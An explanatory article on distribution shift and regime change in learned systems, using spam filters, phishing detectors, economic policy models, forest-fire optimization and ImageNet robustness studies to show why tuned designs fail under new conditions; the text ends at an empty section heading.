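# Distribution shift and regime change in learned systems: why tuned designs fail when training conditions change

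## What is a tuned design, and what counts as a change of training conditions?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was fitted to and the data it later receives. It is the best-studied of a larger family of problems. Engineers seldom derive the parts of an AI system from theory. They try several versions, keep the one that scores best, and continue to use it after the conditions they tested it under have changed. Those conditions make up the *training regime*: the data, the objective, the training procedure and the scale. A *tuned design* is any choice (a feature, a rule, an architecture, a setting, a prompt) that someone selected because it performed best in one regime.

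A spam filter built on hand-picked words is a very simple tuned design. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) found that checking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months writing tests of this kind before he gave up on them, because the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. The word "click" worked because spammers around 2002 used it often and Graham's correspondents rarely did, not because of anything inherent in advertising.

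### The parts of a filter

A *feature* is a measurable property of the input, such as the presence of "click". A *model* is the function that turns features into an output, here a verdict on the message, and its *weights* are the numbers that set how much each feature counts. In a rule list a person sets them. Graham's second filter took them from data: he counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages and turned the counts into a spam probability for each word. For a new message the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

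P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

On his own mail, Graham reported, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged nothing innocent.

The *architecture* is the form of the model, which people choose before fitting it to data. Multiplying word probabilities is an architecture, and it carries an *inductive bias*, an assumption about the solution made before seeing any data. It assumes that each word occurs independently of the others within spam and within legitimate mail, which is plainly false. "Offers" had a spam probability of 0.96 in Graham's mail, but he expected about 0.99 for "special offers" and 0.1 or less for "approach offers", as in "this approach offers". A model of single words cannot represent this difference, however much mail it gets. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues built a filter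 on the same assumption and therefore did not trust the filter's exact probabilities.

*Hyperparameters* are settings that people choose before training. Graham chose many for his spam filter. He counted each word in legitimate mail twice to avoid flagging innocent messages, kept word probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, assigned 0.4 to words the filter had not seen, and flagged any message that scored above 0.9. He found several of these settings by trial and error. Sahami and colleagues kept the 500 most informative features and acknowledged that they had not searched rigorously for that number. The "best" settings in the definition of a tuned design are therefore often only the best of the few that someone tried.

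The *objective* is the quantity that fitting minimizes or maximizes, such as the number of misfiled messages. *Pretraining* is fitting a model to a large body of general data before applying it to a particular task. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing detectors that rely on pretraining. A pretrained network converts each email into 1,536 numbers, and a small classifier fitted to labelled mail uses those numbers instead of hand-picked words.

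### Three ways for the mail to change

Write x for a message and y for its label, spam or legitimate. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination, and, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, it splits in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution p(x, y) differs between training and use. The named kinds of shift differ in which factor of that distribution changes.

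In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. This happens when criminals use a language model to reword phishing emails, because the wording changes but the emails are still fraudulent. According to earlier work cited in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), filters that rely on keywords and fixed rules degrade significantly on such emails. The effect varies by method, though. Hakim and colleagues found that a classifier trained on word frequencies in human-written emails caught 91.7% of machine-written phishing, about the same as its rate for human-written phishing. A method that matched emails to known phishing by shared words caught 27.2% of machine-written phishing, down from 44.0% for human-written phishing.

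*Label shift* is a change in p(y), here the share of spam in the mail, while p(x | y), the wording of spam and of legitimate messages, stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a filter trained on mail that is half spam and used on mail that is only 10% spam. With Graham's "click" test, about 1 flagged message in 67 would be innocent in the first case and about 1 in 8 in the second, even though the wording of both kinds of mail is unchanged. Real swings can be as large. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, cites a trial in which the share of spam in one person's daily mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

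*Concept shift* is a change in p(y | x) that comes from the relation between message and label itself, so that the same message should now get a different label. Graham wanted each user to decide what counts as spam, so when a filter moves from one user to another, a mortgage offer that was spam to the first may be something the second asked for.

These types of shift overlap. When "click" became weaker evidence in the label-shift example, p(y | x) changed too, as Bayes' theorem requires. The example counts as label shift rather than concept shift only because p(x | y) stayed the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues try to separate the types by cause. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, as with card fraud, and label shift for problems where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Spam fits both descriptions, since the sender's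 intention shapes the wording and the reader's judgement of the wording supplies the label. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

Whether a change counts as a concept shift also depends on the choice of features. Fawcett describes how "nigeria" and "assistance" became strong signs of spam when letters about stranded Nigerian bank accounts became common. Anyone reading such a letter in full would have called it spam in either period, so the concept changed little for whole messages. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) likewise notes that people's understanding of an unwanted message may stay the same while the statistics of spam change. But the spam probability of a single word is an average over all the messages that contain it, and that average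 changes when the mix of messages changes. The Nigerian letters were therefore a concept shift for a filter that works from the word alone.

### When the mail stays the same

A regime can also change while p(x, y) stays the same, and a change of objective is the easiest such case to overlook. A filter should flag a message with spam probability p only if (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm is less than p times the cost of a missed spam. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 99.9%, which is right if losing a legitimate letter is 999 times as bad as letting a spam into the inbox. Graham's threshold of 0.9 implies a ratio of 9, leaving aside his double counting. Fawcett points out that the true ratio depends on the user and on whether the filter deletes spam permanently or moves it to a folder for review. Switching from deletion to a folder therefore changes the objective, even if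 the messages stay the same.

Costs and label shares turn out to be interchangeable here. Fawcett borrows from earlier work a quantity that combines them, with c_miss for the cost of a missed spam and c_alarm for the cost of a false alarm:

p(spam) · c_miss / (p(spam) · c_miss + p(legitimate) · c_alarm)

The probability-cost value, which combines the share of spam with the relative harm of false alarms and misses, runs from 0 to 1, and which of two filters performs better can depend on it. With false alarms counted as ten times as bad as misses, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 during the month in which spam varied from 32% to 90% of mail. Fawcett thinks it reasonable to expect the ranking of filters to change somewhere in a range that wide.

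The *training procedure* is the method that finds the weights. In Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, people write the rules and a program fits a score for each one. Early versions used a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate sets of scores and keeps the better ones. Around version 3.0, the developers replaced it with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights the program improves through many small corrections, because it did the same job much faster. The task and the rules could stay the same. In larger networks, the procedure also includes choices such as the learning rate, which is the size of each correction.

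*Scale* covers the number of weights (or parameters), the amount of data and the amount of compute (the arithmetic done in training). Sahami and colleagues fitted their main filter to 1,538 messages, while Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of roughly a million. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the language models that Hakim and colleagues tried on phishing, has about 70 billion weights. A limit of 500 features that gave reliable results on 1,538 messages may be far too low for a million, and the small experiment can't show whether it is. Graham guessed that some of his constants would need less attention as his collection grew, because the counts would replace some of his manual tuning. He may be right, but he had not tested this on a larger collection.

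### Frozen tests and re-tuned tests

There are two ways to test whether a tuned design still works under new conditions. A *frozen test* runs the finished system unchanged. A *re-tuned test* keeps the design but fits its weights or settings again under the new conditions.

Arguments about learned systems often confuse a frozen system with the procedure that refits it. Graham was hopeful about learned filters because they "evolve with the spam". When senders misspell a word to slip past a fixed list, the misspelling soon acquires a high spam probability. This happens only if someone keeps refitting the filter. If Graham's program is frozen, it gives the new spelling a probability of 0.4, which is slightly on the innocent side and too close to 0.5 to count for much. Sahami and colleagues rightly complained that users must constantly refine hand-built rules as junk mail changes, but a learned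 filter also needs upkeep. *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a procedure for re-tuning rules, in which about fifteen volunteers sort their mail by hand and a program fits new scores. The developers describe it as labour-intensive and do it infrequently, so every user runs a frozen system between rounds.

Hakim and colleagues report results for both tests. They trained three kinds of phishing classifier on older public mail and set each threshold to flag 1% of legitimate messages. On a collection from 2025, the frozen classifiers flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of legitimate messages. The researchers estimate that a hospital receiving 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. They then kept the weights fixed and reset only the thresholds, using labels from the 2025 mail. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the same classifiers caught 66% to 74% of the phishing. The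 classifiers could therefore still rank phishing above legitimate mail fairly well, and much of the failure came from the threshold. An organisation without labelled mail of its own cannot reset the threshold this way, so the frozen result still matters to it.

The ranking of designs can also reverse when conditions change. Hakim and colleagues' detector, CyberCane, scores an email by its resemblance to known phishing and uses legitimate mail only to set the threshold. When frozen, it flagged 5.4% of legitimate messages in the 2025 collection, well over its limit but far less than its rivals flagged. When the legitimate mail for fitting and testing came from the same source, CyberCane lost that advantage and caught four to six percentage points less phishing than the ordinary classifiers. Frozen learned models also differ from one another. *SpamDam* (2024) ran four text-message spam models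 on later messages and found that the share of spam they caught fell at very different rates.

### From hand-engineered to learned

Part of a system is *hand-engineered* if people specified it from their knowledge of the problem, and *learned* if an optimisation procedure fitted it to data. Almost all working systems combine both.

| System | What people chose | What a program fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
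| "Click" rule | The word and the verdict | Nothing |
| Physics-based weather model | Equations and grid | Some constants |
| Apache SpamAssassin | Rules, and final adjustments to the scores | A score for each rule |
| Sahami and colleagues | About 55 special features, the limit of 500, the threshold | Which features to keep, and their probabilities |
| Graham | What counts as a word, and the constants | A probability for each word |
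| Large language model | Tokenizer, architecture, optimizer | Billions of weights |

Designs that mix hand-picked and learned parts can be the strong ones. Using words alone, Sahami and colleagues' email filter caught 94.3% of junk, and 97.1% of what it flagged was junk. After they added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu", the figures rose to 98.3% and 100%. Most of those 20 features came from one short brainstorming meeting. The test set held only 251 messages, so a gain of a few points reflects only a handful of emails. Still, many of the phrases came from an existing rule set that the learned filter easily outperformed, which suggests that the old rules contained useful knowledge but combined it badly.

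Engineers still make many choices about a language model by hand. Before training, they choose a *tokenizer*, which cuts text into the units the network receives, and an *optimizer*, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Graham made choices about tokenizing in 2002, when he decided to treat dollar signs as parts of words and ignore strings made up only of digits. Even a weather model that solves the equations of fluid motion contains constants, for example in its formulas for clouds and turbulence, that modellers adjust until its output agrees with observations.

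## Why does a design that was best under one set of conditions fail under another?

A tuned design can fail in new conditions for at least five reasons, and several often act together. New settings fix some failures and new data fix others. Sometimes the design was never better than its rivals.

### The best setting moves

Suppose an engineer tunes one hyperparameter h, such as a learning rate, and L(h) is the resulting error. At the best value h* the slope of L is zero, so close to h* the extra error grows with the square of the distance:

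L(h) ≈ L(h*) + ½k(h − h*)²

The constant k is the curvature, or how sharply the error rises on either side of the best value. If the lowest possible error is 5% and a setting one doubling away from the best value adds 0.1 percentage points, two doublings add 0.4 points and four add 1.6. An engineer who stops searching one doubling short of the optimum loses almost nothing, so has little reason to continue. If new conditions move the optimum three doublings further away, the old setting is four doublings off and its error is 1.6 points above the minimum. If the optimum moves three doublings the other way, it passes the old setting and ends up two doublings beyond it, which adds only 0.4 points.

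*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, 2025) found that the error surface is complicated in general but becomes simple near the optimum. This held for language-model pretraining, finetuning (further training on a particular task) and image classification, and the simple region determined the results of a random search after only one or two tries. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) approximates the surface near the optimum as a quadratic plus normally distributed noise, and reports that this works over a large region. With several hyperparameters, the curvature differs by direction, and some directions are nearly flat. If the optimum moves along a flat direction, even a long way, the old settings still perform almost as well as the new optimum.

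New conditions can also raise L(h*), the lowest error the design can reach. Re-tuning removes the quadratic term but not this increase, while a test with frozen settings measures the two together. Engineers have rules for adjusting the learning rate as a model grows, which aim to keep h near h* without a new search.

### The search rewarded luck

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that determines, for example, the initial weights) end with slightly different scores. The spread of those scores is the *noise floor*. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.002 and a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect. Each score is the original score plus a random error, and the researcher keeps the highest. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to gain about 0.0037 (1.87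 × 0.002) on average, but its expected gain on a retest with a new seed is zero.

The false gain grows slowly with the number of variants tried. The best of 100 useless changes appears to gain about 0.0050. Averaging each variant over four seeds halves the noise and therefore the false gain.

Most real searches include some changes that help a little. If the true effects of the 20 variants vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, on top of the same noise, the winner's measured gain will average about 0.0042, of which only 0.0008 is real. The real fraction of the gain equals the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, here one fifth.

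A design that gained 0.0042 in the old regime and gains 0.0008 in the new one can look as if it transferred badly even if its true effect never changed, because luck may have inflated the first measurement. Rerunning the original comparison in the old regime, with new seeds and fresh test examples, shows which explanation is right. New seeds alone do not remove luck that came from the original test examples.

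### Built-in knowledge stands in for data

Suppose a company wants to predict the average delivery time for parcels on a route. A dispatcher's rule of thumb is 0.2 days too high, so its squared error is 0.04 however much data the company has. A learner averages the times of n past parcels. If individual times have a variance of 20, the expected squared error of that average is 20/n. With 100 parcels, the learner's error is 0.20, so the rule is more accurate. With 500 parcels, both errors are 0.04, and with 5,000 the learner's error is 0.004, a tenth of the rule's.

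The tie at 500 is a *crossover point*, the amount of data or compute at which one design overtakes another. Statisticians call the rule's systematic error *bias* and the learner's sampling error *variance*. Real architectures have both kinds of error, and one architecture can also overtake another as the amount of data grows.

Now the route changes and the rule's squared error rises to 0.25, which means that it is half a day off. A learner refitted on 100 new parcels has an error of 0.20. That narrowly beats the rule but is fifty times the learner's error before the change. The crossover point has fallen from 500 parcels to 80. A learner that nobody refits goes on predicting the old average, and its error depends on which way the true average moved:

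| Squared error | Before the change | True average falls by 0.3 days | True average rises by 0.7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's rule | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learner fitted to 5,000 old parcels | 0.004 | 0.094 | 0.494 |
| Learner refitted on 100 new parcels | (no new data yet) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The frozen learner is the best of the three in one case and the worst in the other, although the rule got worse by the same amount in both. Refitting from scratch on a small new sample can therefore do harm. A weighted average of the old and new estimates does better than any of the three. Its error is about 0.064 in the first case, with a third of the weight on new data, and about 0.142 in the second, with about 70% on new data. But choosing the weight requires some idea of how far the average moved.

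*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) works out this trade-off for classifiers. Its formula for the best weighting of old and new data depends on the amount of each, the complexity of the classifier and the distance between the two sets of data. With values chosen to resemble a task of classifying product reviews as positive or negative, the formula gives the old data no weight once there are about 3,130 labelled new cases. This holds even if the supply of old data is infinite, because old data from a different source leave some error that no quantity of them can remove. The cut-off comes from an upper limit on the error, so the true best weighting may differ. In tests on Amazon reviews, though, the formula's weighting also gave low error.

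### The design relies on a proxy

Many features predict the label only because they happen to accompany it in the training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, a standard test of this problem, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with a background of water or land. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. A classifier that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time. If a classifier that examines the bird itself reaches 93%, training favours the one that uses the background. On new photographs where the background matches only half the time, the background classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the other's stays near 93%.

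This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what its designers wanted it to recognise. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, call the result an "accurate-but-incorrect predictor". Testing on held-out photographs from the same source cannot reveal the shortcut, because the background predicts the label just as well there. People also choose proxies, as Graham did with the word "click".

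Sometimes the link breaks because people react to a decision based on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The equations in such a model summarise decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect. Because expectations depend on policy, changing the policy also changes the equations meant to predict its effects.

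His best-known example is the *Phillips curve*, an apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's version, producers see the price of their own good before they can observe the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each producer partly mistakes the rise for higher demand for its own good and makes more. Leaving out the normal trend, output responds only to the surprise:

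output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5% above trend, and people have long expected 2% inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend, and an economist who fits a line to the data finds a stable relation. A government then raises inflation to 4% permanently, hoping to gain that 1% every year. People come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend. Erratic policy also reduces s, because producers learn that most price changes reflect general inflation.

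The errors can be large. Lucas examined a standard estimate of how much an investment tax credit would raise firms' spending on equipment. The estimate assumed that firms regarded every change in the credit as permanent. But governments wanted the credit as a temporary stimulus, and firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect, and about 7 times in the extreme case. He expected that modeling investment delays more realistically would reduce the first ratio somewhat.

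Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were good. Forecasters refitted their equations often and corrected them for recent errors. That success came from re-tuning under a policy that changed little, so it was not evidence that the models could predict the effects of a different policy. He also thought economists could predict the response to a policy that followed a clear rule people knew in advance. Keynesian economists later questioned whether his argument explained the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. His argument doesn't show how large the effect is in a given case. Spam filters have the same problem, because spammers change their wording in response to the filter.

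### Parts depend on one another

Engineers usually tune the parts of a system together, so the best version of one part depends on the others. Suppose a spam filter flags messages that score above 0.9, and most spam scores about 0.95. A new scoring model separates spam from legitimate mail more accurately but scores most spam at about 0.85. If the threshold stays at 0.9, the filter will miss most spam, and engineers who test the new model without changing the threshold will reject the better model.

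In the late 1990s, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle studied a more general form of this dependence. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they model a forest as a 32 by 32 grid in which each cell is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards. Sparks are more common in some parts of the grid, and the designer knows the pattern. One of Carlson and Doyle's procedures starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. This produces compact blocks of trees separated by empty firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks are common and large ones where they are rare. The yield exceeds 0.9, at densities where random planting would lose most of the forest.

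A smaller example is a forest of 100 trees, half in the west and half in the east, where 99% of sparks fall in the west. The designer divides the west into ten plots of 5 trees and leaves the east as one block of 50. The expected loss per spark is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50, or about 5.5 trees. Eleven equal plots across the whole forest would lose about 9.1. If sparks start to fall evenly across both halves, the tuned forest loses 27.5 trees per spark, while the equal plots still lose about 9.1.

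In Carlson and Doyle's model, when a forest designed for concentrated sparks receives uniform ones, larger fires become more frequent than smaller ones. The design is also extremely sensitive to flaws. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next block, whereas small changes to a randomly planted forest don't alter its distribution of fires. Carlson and Doyle use the term *highly optimized tolerance* for systems that optimization protects against the disturbances their designer expected but exposes to others. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002) they describe such systems as "robust yet fragile". Designers can reduce the fragility by accepting a yield below the maximum, for example by planting fewer trees.

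The authors stress that the forest is a toy model. Their wider examples are highways, computer networks, power grids and organisms, so applying the model to learned systems is an analogy. *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (2000) reports excellent agreement between the theory and data on web traffic and real forest fires. But that agreement is weak evidence that optimization caused the fragility, because it concerns how often events of each size occur, and other mechanisms produce similar distributions.

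### What learning theory can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do when the data change. Let S be the old data source, T the new one and H the family of classifiers under consideration. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The left side is the error of h on new data, and ε_S(h) is its error on old data. D measures how much the two sources differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H have a rate of disagreement on old inputs and a rate on new ones. Half of D is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs, and estimating it requires no labels. The square-root term allows for having only m′ unlabelled examples from each source. The d in it is the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of points that H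 can label in every possible way. λ is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement differs by at most ½D between old and new data. On old data, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) plus the error of h* on old data. Adding these terms gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

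λ is the term that nobody can check in advance. Suppose a filter misfiles 2% of one user's mail, and a second user receives exactly the same mix of messages but judges 20% of them differently. D is zero because the messages are identical. Yet on each disputed message any classifier is wrong for one user or the other, so λ is at least 0.20 and the bound is at least 22%. The real error for the second user lies between 18% and 22%, and no amount of unlabelled mail would reveal it. Estimating λ requires labels from the new source, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt an old classifier. They ignored λ for product reviews, on the assumption that words of praise mean much the same for every product.

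*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a meaningful bound needs terms for both the difference in inputs and the difference in labelling. Many methods try to lower D by transforming inputs so that old and new data look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) warns that this cannot be expected to succeed if λ is large.

The bound is also too loose to give useful error figures. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews and applied to clothing reviews, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) attributes the looseness to the fact that the bound does not include any adaptation strategy. A high value therefore does not predict failure. The estimated distance did help to rank sources, since classifiers trained on more distant kinds of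 review made more errors on clothing. The bound also keeps the classifier family and the error measure fixed, so it does not cover a change of scale or objective.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a model with a simple feature and a complex one withstands shifts in the simple feature better than shifts in the complex one. The usual bound on error after a shift multiplies the model's entire error on the training distribution by the largest factor by which any combination of features can become more common. Their bound applies that factor mainly to the error in the simple part, which the model learns faster. It multiplies the larger error in the complex part only by the shift in the complex feature.

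For example, suppose some combinations of features become 20 times as common, but values of the complex feature become at most twice as common. Suppose also that the error is 0.001 in the simple part and 0.02 in the complex part. Leaving out constants and noise, the usual bound is 20 × (0.001 + 0.02) = 0.42, while the new bound is roughly 20 × (0.001 + 0.02²) + 2 × 0.02, or about 0.07.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The change must be a covariate shift, which affects only the inputs. The true relation must be the sum of a function of the simple feature and a function of the complex feature. Both functions must be bounded, and the model must be able to represent them. The functions available for the complex feature must also be rich enough to correct any error in the simple part that the complex feature can predict.

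The researchers then tested the idea beyond those assumptions. They called one feature simpler than another if a network predicted it with less error on unshifted data. In Waterbirds, the background is simpler than the type of bird, and changing the share of each background hurt accuracy less than changing the share of each type of bird. A simulated robot arm, trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations of pushing an object, performed better under a wider range of object masses than under a wider range of joint damping (resistance to motion). The researchers found similar patterns in satellite images and photographs of faces. They averaged the results of every experiment over four runs.

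This seems to conflict with shortcut learning, where a simple feature such as the background causes the failure. The theorem's assumptions explain much of the difference. If the training data include enough waterbirds on land, fitting can estimate how much the background matters, and a later change in backgrounds does little harm. If every waterbird in training stood on water, then any waterbirds on land in the new data are infinitely more common than they were in training, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

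## How is the damage measured?

Suppose two systems do the same job and each score is a percentage of correct answers. The numbers are invented.

| System | Old conditions | New conditions, frozen | New conditions, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Learned | 88 | 76 | 87 |

When conditions change, the hand-built system loses 20 points if it is frozen and 10 if it is re-tuned. The learned system loses 12 points if frozen and 1 if re-tuned. The hand-built system is 2 points ahead under the old conditions, 6 behind when both are frozen and 7 behind when both are re-tuned, so which system looks better depends on which comparison someone reports.

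The 10 points that the hand-built system still loses may come from a flaw in its design, a harder task, or both. Blurred photographs, for example, lower the score that any system can reach. But the learned system scores 87 on the new task, so the best possible score is at least 87, and a drop in that score can explain at most 3 of the 10 points. The other 7 come from the design or from poor re-tuning. The harder task could explain all of the one point that the learned system still loses.

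In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) trained networks on photographs of some varieties of an object and tested them on others, as if a network had to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after seeing only poodles and terriers. In most cases accuracy fell by more than 30%, while people who sorted the same photographs lost little accuracy on the new varieties. Refitting only the last layer on the new varieties recovered much of the networks' loss. Networks trained entirely on the new varieties did better still, so the task was learnable. A "re-tuned" score therefore depends on how much of the system is refitted.

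A more recent example comes from *probes*, small classifiers that here use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that frozen probes performed worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially those with long answers. Linear probes fitted separately to each task worked well, so the activations still contained the information.

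### Effective robustness

A frozen score mixes a system's quality before the change with its ability to withstand the change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model that scores 76% is the more accurate of the two on shifted data, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. To separate the two effects, they define *effective robustness* as

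ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary test data and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data. The baseline β is a curve, fitted to many standard models, that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. If models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 68% on shifted data, one that scores 73% has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that scores 68% has an effective robustness of zero, even though its accuracy fell by 12 points.

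A training method can raise effective robustness (ρ) while making a model worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (tiny image changes computed to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet-50, a common type of network, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so the ordinary version would have been the better choice for those videos.

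### The ImageNet re-collection

A baseline curve is useful only if models follow one. Strong evidence that they do came from an attempt to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the published scores. The researchers took new photographs from Flickr, the original source, with upload dates from a similar period, and crowd workers marked the images that fitted each label. The researchers then chose 10,000 images, now called ImageNetV2, so that the *selection frequency*, the share of workers who accept an image's label, matched that of the original set. They also built a new test set of about 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

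Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If tuning on the old test images had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. They gained more. On ImageNetV2 the scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Fisher vectors, the leading method before convolutional networks, fell by about the same number of points, from 35.1% to 24.1%. This result is weak evidence about older designs because the researchers' version of the method scored well below the published one.

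Re-tuning recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network had lost about 8 points, and a search over the learning rate and two other hyperparameters raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding about 1,000 of the new images to the training data raised accuracy from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they instead picked the ImageNet candidates that workers had accepted most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original set.

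*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the extra difficulty to chance. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was a rough estimate. Suppose a confusing Flickr photograph that 60% of people would accept happens to get eight votes out of ten. The procedure would match it with an ImageNet photograph that 80% of people really would accept. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, so images that had scored too high by luck were common among those chosen. The same effect makes the best of 20 useless changes look like an improvement.

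With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop. The other 8 or so points reflect a harder test, so they are not evidence that the networks had overfitted to the old one. A test that is harder for networks may not be harder for people, however. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the most difficult CIFAR-10 images, and the students averaged 0.8 points higher on the new set than on the old.

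Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on naturally occurring shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, but the gains were small. Effective robustness was +2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 classes, +1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.23 for one trained on 300 million images.

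### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data for ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996) and 98.4% for satellite photographs (R² = 0.984), where models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other classical methods lay on the same lines as deep networks. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

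The lines are straightest after a *probit* transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this works. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties are normally distributed, then

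Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

where v falls as the average difficulty rises, and u is 1 if the spread of difficulties stays the same. With u = 1, a shift that takes models from 80% to 68% has v = 0.47 − 0.84 = −0.37. The same shift takes a model from 88% to 79% and another from 90% to 82%.

If that line held for the two invented systems, the frozen hand-built system (70) would be 12 points below it and the frozen learned system (76) 3 points below, so both would have negative effective robustness. After re-tuning, the learned system reaches 87, well above the 79 the line predicts. The line describes how frozen models usually perform and does not limit how well re-tuned ones can perform.

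Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear in an idealised case. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. This multiplies a linear classifier's probit accuracy by roughly α/γ, with an error that shrinks as 1/√d, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. The proof fails if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifier, or if noise changes the shape of the clouds. In a test of the second case on CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44 when the added noise was equal in every direction, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

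### Where the line breaks

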